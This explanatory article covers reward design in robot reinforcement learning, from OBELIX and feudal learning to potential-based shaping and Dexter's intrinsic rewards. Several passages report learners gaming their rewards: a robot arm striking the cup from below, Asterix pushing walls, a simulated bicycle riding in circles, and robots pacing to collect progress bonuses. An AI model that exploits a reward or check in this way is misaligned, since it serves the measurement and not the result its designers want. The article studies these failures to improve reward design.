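# Rewarding robots for finding objects and identifying properties rather than for their movements

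## What a robot's reward can be attached to

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise later scores. Robots have learned this way to push boxes and to return table tennis balls over a net. In each case, a designer first had to decide what would earn the reward. The designer can reward a movement, such as keeping an arm on a set path, or the result the movement is meant to achieve, such as finding an object or correctly naming the heavier of two boxes. The two choices can produce robots that behave identically as long as the object stays where the designer put it.

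### Policy, return and belief

Training runs in steps. At each step the robot receives an observation (a camera image, its joint angles, a touch reading) and takes an action, such as a torque for each motor. The rule that maps what the robot has observed to its next action is the policy. One run from a starting position to an end, say the object found or the time used up, is an episode. The learning algorithm does not look for the policy with the largest next reward. It looks for the largest return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

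return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it follows the first action but counts for only 0.35 if it follows the eleventh. A small γ produces policies that Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, call myopic. These policies favor immediate rewards and may perform poorly when the important rewards come later.

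The basic theory assumes that the learner can observe the state of the world, meaning everything relevant to what happens next, but robots mostly can't. Kober and colleagues point out that vastly different states may look alike to a robot's sensors, so it often has to track its uncertainty along with its best estimate. Search is the clearest example, because the robot can't observe the position of the object it is looking for. It can instead keep a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states, and revise it after every action and observation.

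Suppose a mug is equally likely to be at place A or place B. A glance towards A detects the mug 80% of the time if it is there, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time if it is at B (invented figures). If the glance detects nothing, the probability that the mug is at A falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.18.

### Four places to attach the reward

If a robot's job is to find a mug, its designer could reward it for how it moves, for example for each step on which the joints follow a prescribed path, the wheels stay on a marked route, or the motors use little torque. This motion-level reward can be calculated at every step, usually from the robot's own sensors, but the calculation does not involve the mug.

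A reward for getting closer to the mug does refer to something outside the robot. It is a common form of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) has a worked-out case, a robot that retrieves objects buried in granular material. With d as the distance between gripper and object, each step earns

20 × (1/(d_now + 0.1) − 1/(d_before + 0.1))

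and a successful retrieval earns 800 on top. If one leaves discounting aside, the approach payments cancel over an episode except for the first and last distances. Moving back and forth therefore earns nothing, and the approach payments can never total more than 200, a quarter of what the retrieval is worth.

Designers do not always manage that balance. Kober and colleagues describe a robot arm that learned ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string up into a cup. The first reward depended only on how near the ball came to the cup. The robot learned to hit the cup from below or from the side, which also brings the ball very close but is easier than catching it. The corrected reward measures the distance only when the ball passes the rim on its way down. The drawback is that a swing that never lifts the ball above the rim gets no reward, and the robot needed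 a human demonstration to start from. After about 75 rounds of learning, the ball regularly went in.

Goal-level reward drops the distance and pays for the outcome: 1 when the robot has found the mug, 0 otherwise. Any route will do.

The reward can also be attached to a correct statement, such as whether a mug is full. The robot ends the episode by reporting "full" or "empty" and earns 1 if the report is true. If the two answers are equally likely, guessing at the first step has an expected return of 0.5. If the robot first spends two steps lifting the mug, and its report is then certain to be right, the return is 0.9² = 0.81 with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Lifting earns no reward itself. It raises the return by making the report more reliable, so a robot that could tell by looking at the mug would have no reason to lift it.

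The level of the reward can be chosen separately from the level of the actions. For example, a policy can output raw motor commands and be rewarded only when it finds the mug. *Support2Sim* (2026) compares pairs of training runs that differ only in the reward. In both runs, the policy issues commands ten times a second to shift and rotate a robot hand and control its gripper. One reward rises through approach, alignment, grasp, lift, transport and release, with penalties for abrupt actions. The other is 1 for success at the final step and 0 otherwise.

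A robot rewarded for an outcome sometimes learns surprising movements. In *AlphaNIST* (2026), a robot learned to assemble parts from a success-or-failure reward that had no term for regrasping. After training, when it had picked up a peg by the middle, the robot would drop it and grasp it again near one end, which left enough of the shaft free to insert the peg completely.

Reward terms for movement can still be useful. Kober and colleagues note that a very hard table tennis stroke may score well but damage the robot, so a designer may want to penalize such strokes. Problems arise when a designer rewards the movement as a substitute for rewarding the result.

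### The mug that moved

Suppose the mug is at A, four steps away along a marked route. B is six steps away and off the route. The episode ends when the robot reaches either place, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

If the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the mug, going to A is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, because the reward comes after the fourth action. If it instead gets 0.1 for each step along the marked route, with each step rewarded only once, going to A is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.344. The same walk is best under both rewards, so someone watching the robot could not tell which one it was trained on.

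Now move the mug to B. The first reward makes going to B worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590 and going to A worth nothing. The second still makes going to A worth 0.344, with no mug there. More training under the second reward would only make the robot better at walking to an empty spot. (These are values of behaviour under a reward. A policy that only ever trained with the mug at A may have learned simply to go to A, even under the first reward.)

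It matters that the robot can earn the reward for the route only once. If every step on the route earned 0.1 and the robot could avoid ending the episode, pacing up and down forever would be worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, nearly three times the value of walking to A.

Adding the two rewards together works with these numbers because, when the mug is at B, B is worth 0.590 and A only 0.344. If the route bonus is raised to 0.2 per step, A is worth 0.688 and becomes the better choice. The switch happens at about 0.17. Nothing in the task identifies this threshold, so a designer who tunes the bonus by hand could cross it without noticing. A bonus of one particular mathematical form is provably safe at any size, and *Beyond Pixels* (2026) relies on this guarantee for its rewards.

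When the mug is equally likely to be at A or B, the best plan without glancing under the goal-level reward is to walk to A, for an expected return of 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.365. If the robot first spends one step on the imperfect glance, then walks to A if it detects the mug and to B if it doesn't, the expected return rises to 0.502, despite the delay. The goal-level reward therefore already favours gathering information, even though its formula has no term for information. Under the route reward, the same glance lowers the return from 0.344 to 0.310, because it only postpones the walk.

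### Goals with an end and goals without one

The goal of finding a mug ends once the robot finds it. Other goals have no such end and need a different reward formula. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* (Dhakan et al., 2018) gives a formula for each of the four types. In all four, the robot receives a higher reward σ when a condition holds and a lower reward φ when it doesn't. In the formulas, S is the state (at step t or the step before), G is the goal, d is a distance and ρ is the threshold for "close enough".

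| Goal type | The robot earns σ at step t if | With the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | d(Sₜ, G) < ρ | keep the mug in view |
| Approach | d(Sₜ, G) < d(Sₜ₋₁, G) and d(Sₜ, G) > ρ | keep getting closer to it |
| Avoidance | d(Sₜ, G) > d(Sₜ₋₁, G) and d(Sₜ₋₁, G) > ρ | keep moving away from it |
| Achievement | d(Eₜ, G) < ρ, where Eₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁ | bring about the change from "on the table" to "in the gripper" |

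The approach reward stops at the threshold, so the robot earns only φ for arriving. A designer who wants it to arrive and stay has to chain an approach goal to a maintenance goal. The achievement reward compares the goal with a change in the state, so it counts the goal as achieved whenever the right change occurs, whatever state the robot ends up in.

A "goal" in this sense need not involve anything outside the robot. Dhakan and colleagues tested the formulas on a simulated e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, whose state consisted of two wheel speeds, a heading and six proximity readings. One of its maintenance goals was "move forward at high speed", which rewarded the robot for its movement. Another was "stop for an obstacle in front", which also depended on the robot's surroundings.

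### The price: rare rewards and someone to judge them

The robot rarely received a reward for that last goal. Over 25,000 steps, Dhakan and colleagues' e-puck satisfied "move backward at high speed" on 888 steps on average, and "stop for an obstacle in front" on 3. They attributed the difference to lack of opportunity, since the only obstacles were the walls of an arena 5 metres square and the sensors reached 6 centimetres. They estimated a 0.002% chance of the robot being in the right place with the right heading and wheel speeds. Shrinking the arena to 25 centimetres square raised the estimated chance to 0.65%.

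Approach rewards had the opposite problem. They were frequent, but that did not show the robot was making progress. The robot received them on 32% to 37% of steps for all twelve goals tested, including one whose combination of sensor readings the researchers could not match to any position of the robot.

A reward given only at rare events is called sparse. In the standard form, which *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) takes as its starting point, the reward is +1 when the task is completed and 0 otherwise. A learner can only improve by comparing attempts, so it can't improve if every attempt returns 0. Kober and colleagues give the example of a table tennis robot rewarded only for winning a match, which might receive that reward so seldom that it would be unlikely to succeed within its working life. Even after a success, the algorithm has to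 work out which of the many preceding actions contributed to it. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* proposes training a classifier to distinguish past successes from past failures, and rewarding the policy for passing through situations typical of the successes.

How bad the problem gets depends on the task and the method. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, never succeeded at a task called Unlock, and a third, TD-MPC2, succeeded 0.02% of the time. The paper's method, which trains a population of policies against a graded score derived from a formal description of the task, succeeded 87.67% of the time. A success rate of zero under a sparse reward is therefore weak evidence that the robot can't do the task.

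In *AlphaNIST*, a sparse success-or-failure reward beat a shaped reward at every scale for which the paper gives both figures, which complicates the usual view that shaping speeds up learning. With about a thousand simulated copies of the assembly task running in parallel, the sparse reward led to 38.6% success, and with about eight thousand copies to 86.9%. The shaped reward stayed near 12% between one and four thousand copies. At 256,000 copies, the sparse reward reached 97.4% and the shaped one 77.4%. The sparse reward needed a great deal of experience to do so well, and it also depended on a selective rule for choosing where episodes began. When training drew starting situations uniformly instead, its success rate at the largest scale fell to 84.3%. This is one family of tasks, and a different shaped reward might have done better. A physical robot can't gather that much experience, since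 each attempt takes real time, wears the hardware and usually needs a person standing by.

Something also has to judge whether the robot reached the goal. In one *Support2Sim* task, the robot must move a marker pen to a disc with a radius of 4 centimetres, and it succeeds only if the pen lies within 15° of horizontal and touches nothing but the table. A simulator stores the pen's position, angle and contacts as numbers, but a robot in a kitchen has to judge them from camera images. If its success detector mistakes some failures for successes, the robot will be rewarded for causing those mistakes. If the reward is for correctly reporting whether the mug is full, somebody has to know the true answer before the robot gives its own.

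## 1991 to 1999: separate rewards for finding, pushing and getting unstuck

A designer can make rewards less rare by splitting a task into parts and rewarding each one. Sridhar Mahadevan and Jonathan Connell of IBM did this in 1991 with OBELIX, a robot that learned to push boxes across a cluttered laboratory. They had first tried to teach it the whole task with a single reward, without success. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), they partly blamed rewards that came too seldom. They instead used separate rewards for finding a box, pushing it and getting free when the robot was stuck.

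### OBELIX and its three rewards

*Automatic Programming of Behavior-based Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan and Connell, 1991) describes OBELIX, a robot with a round, three-wheeled base 12 inches across. It had eight sonar units, four facing forward and two on each side. Each supplied two bits, NEAR for something 9 to 18 inches away and FAR for something 18 to 30 inches away. An infrared detector on the front supplied the BUMP bit, which came on when something was right against the robot. The last bit, STUCK, came on when the motor current for forward motion rose above a threshold, a sign that the robot was pushing against something that wouldn't move.

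Eighteen bits make 262,144 possible states. In each state, the robot had to choose one of five actions: go forward, or turn in place by 22 or 45 degrees to the left or right. The boxes were empty cartons of about a cubic foot.

Mahadevan and Connell split the job into three modules, each with its own reward and learned policy. They set by hand when each module could take control and which had priority. Getting unwedged took priority over pushing, and pushing over finding.

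| Module | When it can control the robot | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Find a box | always, if neither of the others applies | +3 if the robot goes forward and a NEAR bit of the central front sonars comes on; −1 if those bits are off; 0 by default |
| Push the box | while pushing, and for 5 steps after losing contact | +1 for going forward with BUMP still on; −3 for losing contact |
| Get unwedged | while stalled, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for being free and able to go forward again; −3 for still being stalled |

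A box rotates unless the robot pushes through its centre of drag, so the robot has to keep turning to hold the box in front of it. Without the five extra steps, the pushing module would lose control as soon as the box slipped away and couldn't correct the mistake.

These rules come close to goal-level rewards because none of them prescribes a path, but each detects success from a few sensor bits that don't quite match the goal. The finder earns +3 for approaching anything that reflects sonar, including a wall, and a wall also turns on BUMP. The priority order limits the effect of this mismatch, because a robot that pushes against a wall soon stalls, and the unwedging module then takes over.

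Other robots exploited gaps of this kind. *RL Lecture 13* (Hayes, 2007) describes a learner called Asterix that behaved badly despite having a good learning curve. It pushed walls instead of boxes, found boxes and then moved away from them, and zoomed around as fast as it could.

### What OBELIX learned

Each OBELIX module used Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the return from taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the action earns reward r and leads to state y, the estimate changes to

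Q(x, a) + β × (r + γ × max Q(y, ·) − Q(x, a))

where max Q(y, ·) is the highest estimate for any action in y, and β sets how far the estimate moves at each update. Repeated updates pass value backwards. Once going forward next to a box has a high estimate, the turn that points the robot at the box acquires one too. The robot took the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

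A training run lasted only 2,000 steps, far too few to visit a quarter of a million states, so each experience also had to change the estimates for similar states. Mahadevan and Connell tried two methods. The first merged some neighbouring sonar bits and then added up the differences between two states, counting a difference in BUMP or STUCK as 5, in a NEAR bit as 2 and in any other bit as 1. States that differed by 2 or less shared their updates, so the robot never generalised from a state with BUMP on to one with BUMP off. The second method grouped states into statistical clusters with similar bits and similar Q values.

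Mahadevan and Connell compared the modular robot with an undivided learner, which earned 1 for pushing a box and 0 otherwise. With clustering, the modular robot pushed a box on 72 of the 2,000 steps and the undivided learner on 35. With the bit-counting method, the figures were 65 and 27. They attribute these low numbers partly to the fact that boxes are hard to detect by sonar.

The factor of two can't be credited to the rewards alone. Unlike the undivided learner, the modular robot also had a hand-written priority order and a little memory, which came from its modules staying active for a few steps after their triggers had gone. The published comparison has only one count for each combination and doesn't show how much the counts would vary between runs.

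At finding boxes, both learning methods beat random actions by a wide margin but fell short of the hand-written program. The clustering version ended with an average reward of 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 3, or 29% of the way from the worst possible score to the best. Over all three modules, Mahadevan and Connell describe the learned performance as close to the program's or better. Getting unwedged is the weakest evidence of learning, because a robot that moves at random also gets free quickly.

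### Subgoals that a learner sets

Mahadevan and Connell chose OBELIX's subgoals themselves, whereas Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, had a learning program choose the subgoals. They tested this in a simulated maze where an agent had to find a goal at an unknown position. One learning module covered the whole maze, four modules below it each covered a quarter, and further levels divided the quarters again. They called a module the manager of the modules directly below it, and called those modules its sub-managers.

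At most levels, a manager can set one of five tasks: move to the neighbouring region to the north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the current region. The task becomes part of the sub-manager's state, and the sub-manager sets a smaller task for the level below. Only the lowest level moves the agent.

Under a rule that Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for completing the task it was set, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. Suppose the manager sets the task "go to the region to the south" when the goal is to the east. The sub-manager earns its reward if it gets the agent to the south, even though the trip doesn't help the agent reach the goal. If the agent doesn't go south but reaches the goal by accident, the sub-manager earns nothing. Lower levels can therefore learn to get around before the agent has ever found the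 goal, even when the final reward is rare.

This is goal-level reward on a small scale, since the task specifies only a region to end up in. Dayan and Hinton contrast it with a system by Jameson, also from 1992, in which the upper level supplied something like a reference trajectory and the lower level's reward depended on the squared distance from it. Jameson's system therefore used a motion-level reward inside the hierarchy, and it still learned to balance a pole for long periods.

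A sub-manager that earns its reward in an empty region is much like the robot that earned a route bonus for walking to the mug's old place. The hierarchy can recover because the manager that set the sub-manager's task is rewarded separately, based on its own task. When the southern region turns out to be empty, the manager can learn to set a different task.

Dayan and Hinton tested almost exactly this by moving the goal in a 32-by-32 maze after the agent had learned to find it. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location. After that it explored efficiently, because its lower levels had already learned to move around the maze, and it outperformed ordinary Q-learning. The first search had also started slowly and finished faster. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either system and warn readers to interpret the results with care.

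One drawback of the hierarchy is that sub-managers must learn to carry out every task a manager might set, including useless ones. The division into squares also produced some bad moves, such as going north from a square where south was better. More seriously, a manager receives only the region the agent is in, but what happens next may depend on details inside that region. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that this can make the problem insoluble at the upper levels.

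### Rewards for events and for progress

*Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (Matarić, 1994) used up to four physical robots that collected pucks and carried them home. Each robot had a wheeled base, a gripper, touch and infrared sensors, and a radio system that estimated its position from two fixed beacons. It also had four ready-made behaviours: wandering safely, moving away from other robots, going home and resting. Grasping a puck, dropping it at home and avoiding obstacles were built-in reflexes.

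The robots had to learn which of the four behaviours to use in each situation. Four conditions defined a situation: whether the robot was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was nearby, and whether it was night according to an internal clock. That makes 16 situations and 64 combinations of situation and behaviour.

Matarić attached rewards to events. A robot gained reward for grasping a puck, dropping it at home or waking up at home, and lost reward for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else. She added two rewards, called progress estimators, that depended on movement relative to something in the world. While carrying a puck, a robot gained reward for moving closer to home and lost reward for moving away. When another robot was close, it gained reward for increasing the distance between them and lost reward otherwise. If a behaviour made no progress for long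 enough, the control program stopped it and selected another.

Progress estimators were meant to reduce the effect of lucky accidents on learning. A robot carrying a puck may enter the home region while avoiding an obstacle. The delivery reward then goes to the wrong behaviour, and the robot needs many more trials to discover that its direction was what mattered. A progress estimator that steadily rewards the robot for getting nearer to home outweighs such accidents.

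Matarić compared three training schemes, running 20 trials of 15 minutes for each. She had worked out the best policy by hand, and she measured how much of it the robots learned.

| Reward | Learning rule | Share of the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a puck only | Q-learning | at most 1/3 |
| All five kinds of event | sum of past rewards | at least 1/2 |
| Events and both progress estimators | sum of past rewards | at least 2/3 |

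The gain from the first row to the second can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the learning rule also changed. Matarić argues that Q-learning's discounting wasn't useful here because the other robots kept interrupting any orderly sequence of behaviours. She may be right, but a test of the reward would have kept the learning rule fixed. The comparison between the second and third rows does isolate the effect of the progress estimators, which improved the result even though radio delays often made the position estimates wrong.

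The share of the reference policy that a robot learned is also different from the number of pucks it delivered. In two situations the learned ranking kept changing because several behaviours worked equally well, so a robot could depart from the reference policy without performing worse. Some other situations rarely occurred, such as carrying a puck past another robot just as night fell, so a robot had few chances to learn what to do in them.

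The robots took longest to learn to find the pucks. Matarić had a progress estimator for going home, because the robots knew roughly where home was. She had none for searching, so a robot could wander correctly for a long time before it found a puck and got a reward.

### When progress pays better than arrival

Matarić's homing estimator charged the robot for moving away from home. Without that charge, a progress reward can teach a robot never to arrive. Suppose a robot starts 4 steps from its target and γ is 0.99. It earns 0.1 for each step closer, pays nothing for steps away, and earns 1 for arriving, which ends the episode. Going straight to the target is worth

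0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³) + 0.99³ = 1.36

Stepping forward and back forever earns 0.1 on every other step, which is worth

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) = 5.03

A good learning algorithm will find the second plan. The designer would have to raise the arrival reward to about 4.8 or cut the bonus to about 0.02 to make going straight the better plan.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), the learner had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. At first it earned rewards for getting closer to the target and received no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

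On each lap of a circle with radius r, the bicycle gets 2r closer to a distant target and then 2r farther away, over a ride of 2πr. If the reward were proportional to the metres gained, circling would earn about 32% as much per metre as riding straight. Ignoring discounting, after about 3,140 metres of circling the bicycle would have earned as much progress reward as it could from the whole direct trip, and it could earn more by continuing to circle.

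Rewarding a robot for being near the target is worse than rewarding it for getting nearer. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) draws this distinction for walking robots. Suppose the robot 4 steps away earned 0.1 × (4 − distance) after every step, plus 1 for arriving. Walking to the target would be worth 1.95, but stopping one step short and staying there would be worth 29.7.

The obvious fix is to penalize steps away. With +0.1 for a step closer and −0.1 for a step back, pacing forever earns a total of only 0.05. The total isn't zero because each penalty comes one step after the reward it cancels, so discounting makes the penalty slightly smaller. The two plans still earn different bonuses, 0.39 for going straight and 0.05 for pacing. Here the right plan earns more, but that may not be true in another task.

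### A bonus that cancels exactly

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that does come with a guarantee. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. A robot that moves from state s to state s′ then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this adds to the return, write out the bonuses for the first three steps from a starting state s₀, each with its discount:

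- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term goes to zero if the episode goes on forever, because γᵀ shrinks to zero, and it is also zero if the episode ends at a state with a potential of zero. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started.

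The same result holds from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the best return available after taking action a in state s, the bonus changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same number from the value of every action in that state, so the best action doesn't change.

For the robot 4 steps from its target, let Φ be −0.1 times the distance. A step from distance 4 to distance 3 gives a bonus of 0.99 × (−0.3) + 0.4 = 0.103, and the step back gives −0.096. The discounted bonuses total 0.4 whether the robot goes straight to the target, paces back and forth forever, or stands still and receives 0.004 per step. Only going straight adds the arrival reward, worth 0.97 after discounting, so its return is 1.37, compared with 0.4 for pacing or standing still.

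Scaling the potential doesn't change this ranking. If the potential were −100 times the distance, every plan would receive the same bonus of 400. A potential-based bonus therefore has no dangerous threshold, unlike the route bonus in the mug example. The rewards for approaching a buried object, described earlier, differ from a potential-based bonus only in lacking the factor γ.

The theorem also has a converse. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any added reward that isn't potential-based may yield suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the task. Roughly, the discounted total of such a bonus can differ between two routes from the same start to the same end. One can then construct a task in which the route with the smaller bonus is better by slightly less than that difference, so that adding the bonus makes the worse route score higher.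 In a particular task, other changes to the reward may also be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set for each task.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, define the process with finite sets of states and actions. The potential must depend on the state alone, and the bonus must use the same γ as the return. If γ is 1, the leftover term no longer shrinks, so the argument holds only if episodes are sure to end.

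Training programs often stop an episode when time runs out, so the state the robot happens to be in at that point can affect its total reward. If the program stops the pacing robot after 100 steps, when it is back at distance 4, the leftover term is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × (−0.4), or about −0.15, and the robot has collected 0.25 instead of 0.4. That does no harm here, but if the potential is high in some dead end, a robot could gain by being there when the episode stops. Setting the potential to zero in the final state removes the problem.

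Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out that the 1999 guarantee is for a single agent. It does not cover Matarić's robots, because several of them learned at once and each robot's environment kept changing as the others changed their behaviour.

The theorem concerns the best policy, which a robot with limited training time may never reach. A badly chosen potential can still send the robot in the wrong direction for most of its training. The task can become almost trivial with a good potential. If Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, a correct step in the example earns a combined reward of exactly zero and a step away earns less, so the robot can identify the right move from the next reward alone. A designer who knew those values would not need a learner, but a rough guess at them can still help.

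Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. A subgoal potential for Matarić's task might be 0.5 while the robot holds a puck and 0 otherwise. Grasping a puck would add 0.5γ to the reward and letting go would subtract 0.5, so the robot could not increase its total reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same puck.

Computing a distance potential requires knowing the distance, a limitation Matarić also met in the search for pucks. Programs that train robots to search whole buildings get the distance from the simulator.

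## 2004 to 2020: rewarding contact with things outside the robot

A designer who can't measure a robot's distance to an object can still detect what happens when the robot reaches it, such as a light coming on or a steady force on the fingertips. Between 2004 and 2020, several research groups rewarded learners for events like these, even when the events weren't part of an assigned task. This is called intrinsic reward, and a program computes it from the robot's own sensing or learning. The groups hoped that a robot that had learned to cause such events would learn later tasks more easily.

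### Surprises in a playroom

Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put a simulated agent in a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks. The agent had an eye, a hand and a marker that it could move around the room. When its eye and hand were on the same object, it could also use that object, such as by flicking the switch or kicking the ball towards the marker. Pressing the blue block turned music on and pressing the red one turned it off, but both looked grey in the dark. The bell rang when the ball hit it. The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was playing.

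Singh and colleagues decided in advance that changes in light and sound would count as salient events. The first time such an event happened, the agent started to learn a skill for bringing it about, together with a model that predicted when the event would follow. Each later occurrence earned

τ × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that the model had given to the event and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, switching on the light earns 1 if the model gave it no chance, and 0.1 once the model predicts it with a probability of 0.9.

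The reward for an event therefore shrank as the agent got better at causing it, and the agent moved on to something else. It learned to use the light switch early and the monkey last. It kept using the switch long after this had stopped earning it much reward, because it needed light to find the blue block. Once it had learned the simpler skills, it needed only a few rewards to learn the harder ones.

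Singh and colleagues then tested whether this play helped with a task. They gave an external reward only when the monkey cried out, which took a sequence of 14 actions. Over 100 repetitions, agents that also earned intrinsic reward learned the task much more easily than agents with the external reward alone.

The formula rewards an event in the room, whatever movements led to it. One weakness is that it keeps rewarding truly random events. If a lamp came on in 30% of attempts whatever the agent did, a perfect model would set P to 0.3, and each success would still earn 0.7. Singh and colleagues call unexpected events one of the simplest possible sources of intrinsic reward, and say that such events can't account for what makes many kinds of exploration interesting.

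### Dexter's reward for settling on a signal

Dexter was a stationary robot at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It had two arms with three-fingered hands, force sensors in its fingertips, and two cameras on a head that could pan and tilt. Hart's dissertation, *The Development of Hierarchical Knowledge in Robot Systems* (2009), grew out of work with this robot. Andrew Barto, one of the three researchers behind the playroom, sat on the dissertation committee.

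In *Learning Generalizable Control Programs* (Hart and Grupen, 2010), Dexter chose among ready-made controllers rather than raw motor commands. A controller is a small feedback program that measures an error and moves some of the motors to reduce it. For example, the tracking controller measures how far a brightly coloured patch is from the centre of the left camera's image and turns the head to centre the patch.

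A controller is always in one of four states: not running, running without a target, moving, or settled. It has no target when, for example, the camera sees no coloured patch. When it has a target, it is moving while the error keeps changing and settled once the error stops changing.

Dexter earned 1 at the moment a controller settled, provided that the controller's signal came directly from the environment. Everything else earned 0. (The full formula multiplies each reward by a habituation factor that depends on past experience, but Hart and Grupen leave it at 1 in their account.) The condition about the environment does most of the work:

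| Controller | What it tries to do | Where its signal comes from | Reward for settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | keep a coloured patch in the centre of the image | the camera | 1 |
| Touch | press each finger inwards with a force of 0.2 newtons | the fingertip sensors | 1 |
| Search | turn the head to a posture where tracking worked before | the robot's memory | 0 |
| Posture | keep the joints near the middle of their range | the joint angles | 0 |
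| Reach | bring the hand to an object's calculated position | a calculation from both camera images | 0 |

Random movement earns nothing either, because it doesn't respond to outside signals. Without the condition, the robot could have earned a reward of 1 by moving its arm to a comfortable position in an empty room. Reaching comes closer to qualifying because its target originates in the camera images, but the rule excludes signals that the robot has transformed. Dexter therefore earned nothing for getting its hand to an object until it also felt the object.

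Whether the controller settles also depends on the environment. It never settles if a patch moves too fast for the head to follow, or if a ball rolls away when the fingers touch it. Hart and Grupen describe the reward as one for discovering affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that a thing makes possible.

The head counts as "settled" when the error stops changing, even if the error is still large. This includes a head that has turned as far as it can with the patch still off-centre. Looking away from a patch and back again would also produce a new reward each time, but the training program prevented this by ending each episode at the first reward.

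### Learning where to look

The first program that Dexter learned, SearchTrack, used only the search and track controllers. Hart and Grupen ran ten trials of 50 episodes. In half of the episodes, an experimenter held a brightly coloured object in front of the robot. In the other half there was no such object, but Dexter could find other bright patches if it looked around.

Dexter learned to try tracking first. If there was nothing to track, it searched and tried again until it found a patch and settled on it. Searching earned no reward, but it raised the return because it led to something the robot could track.

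The search controller chose postures from a map of where tracking had succeeded before. The map was flat at the start of a trial, so early searches had no preferred direction. After 50 episodes, it had a large peak where the experimenter held up objects and a smaller one at a bright window to the robot's left. The window was a valid target under this reward because the tracking controller could settle on it as well as on a toy.

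Hart and Grupen repeated the experiment with two extra actions, each of which ran both controllers at once but gave priority to a different one. In every state, Dexter learned to choose the action that gave priority to tracking. This let it stop searching as soon as a patch came into view, without waiting for its head to finish turning. Dexter seemed to do slightly better with the combined actions, but the difference was not statistically significant, because 20% of its choices were random and some searches were luckier than others.

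To settle the matter, they ran both learned policies in a simulation, with 50 trials of 10 episodes each. They switched off the random choices and made every search succeed at the first attempt. The combined policy earned clearly more reward per change of state. A successful search takes five changes of state with single actions and three with the combined one, judging by the published diagrams of the two policies. The simulation confirms that difference but doesn't measure how much time a physical robot would save.

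SearchTrack also worked with other signals. Hart and Grupen replaced bright colour with motion, and later had Dexter run the program on thirty bands of hue, saturation and brightness. Dexter stayed on each band until it had fifty successes or ten failed searches. Most bands had something to track, and the maps together described what the robot would normally see. Hart and Grupen suggest that a departure from this background could prompt the robot to reach out and touch whatever had appeared.

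### From seeing to touching

For the second program, ReachTouch, Dexter could use SearchTrack as a single action, along with reaching, touching and two combinations of them. SearchTrack no longer earned a reward of its own. If it had, the robot could have ended an episode with a reward of 1 by looking at the window.

Dexter ran one trial of 25 episodes. In about half, a person presented a bright object to it. In most of the others, the object was in front of Dexter but outside the cameras' initial view, and in about a tenth there was no object. Dexter learned to start by reaching, with the touch controller taking over as soon as the fingers felt something. If it had no target to reach for, it ran SearchTrack to find one and reached again. It grabbed the object in every episode that had one.

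Sometimes the target was the window. The arm then stopped with the hand in the air, the touch controller had no force to respond to, and Dexter received no reward. The same policy had sent the hand towards both the window and the toy, and only the result of the reach differed.

Hart and Grupen later used another 50 episodes to teach Dexter when ReachTouch would work, placing objects out of reach half of the time. From the successes and failures, the robot learned that it was likely to fail if the object was more than 1.17 metres in front of it or too far to one side.

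Under this reward, Dexter lost only time when a reach failed. An earlier version from 2006, described by Hart, Ou and colleagues in *A Framework for Learning Declarative Structure*, also subtracted 0.2 for each action. It gave the robot 1 for seeing a new region against the background and 1 for touching something. The robot learned in about ten episodes to search for a foam ball, reach for it and grasp it. Those three actions earn 2 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 before discounting.

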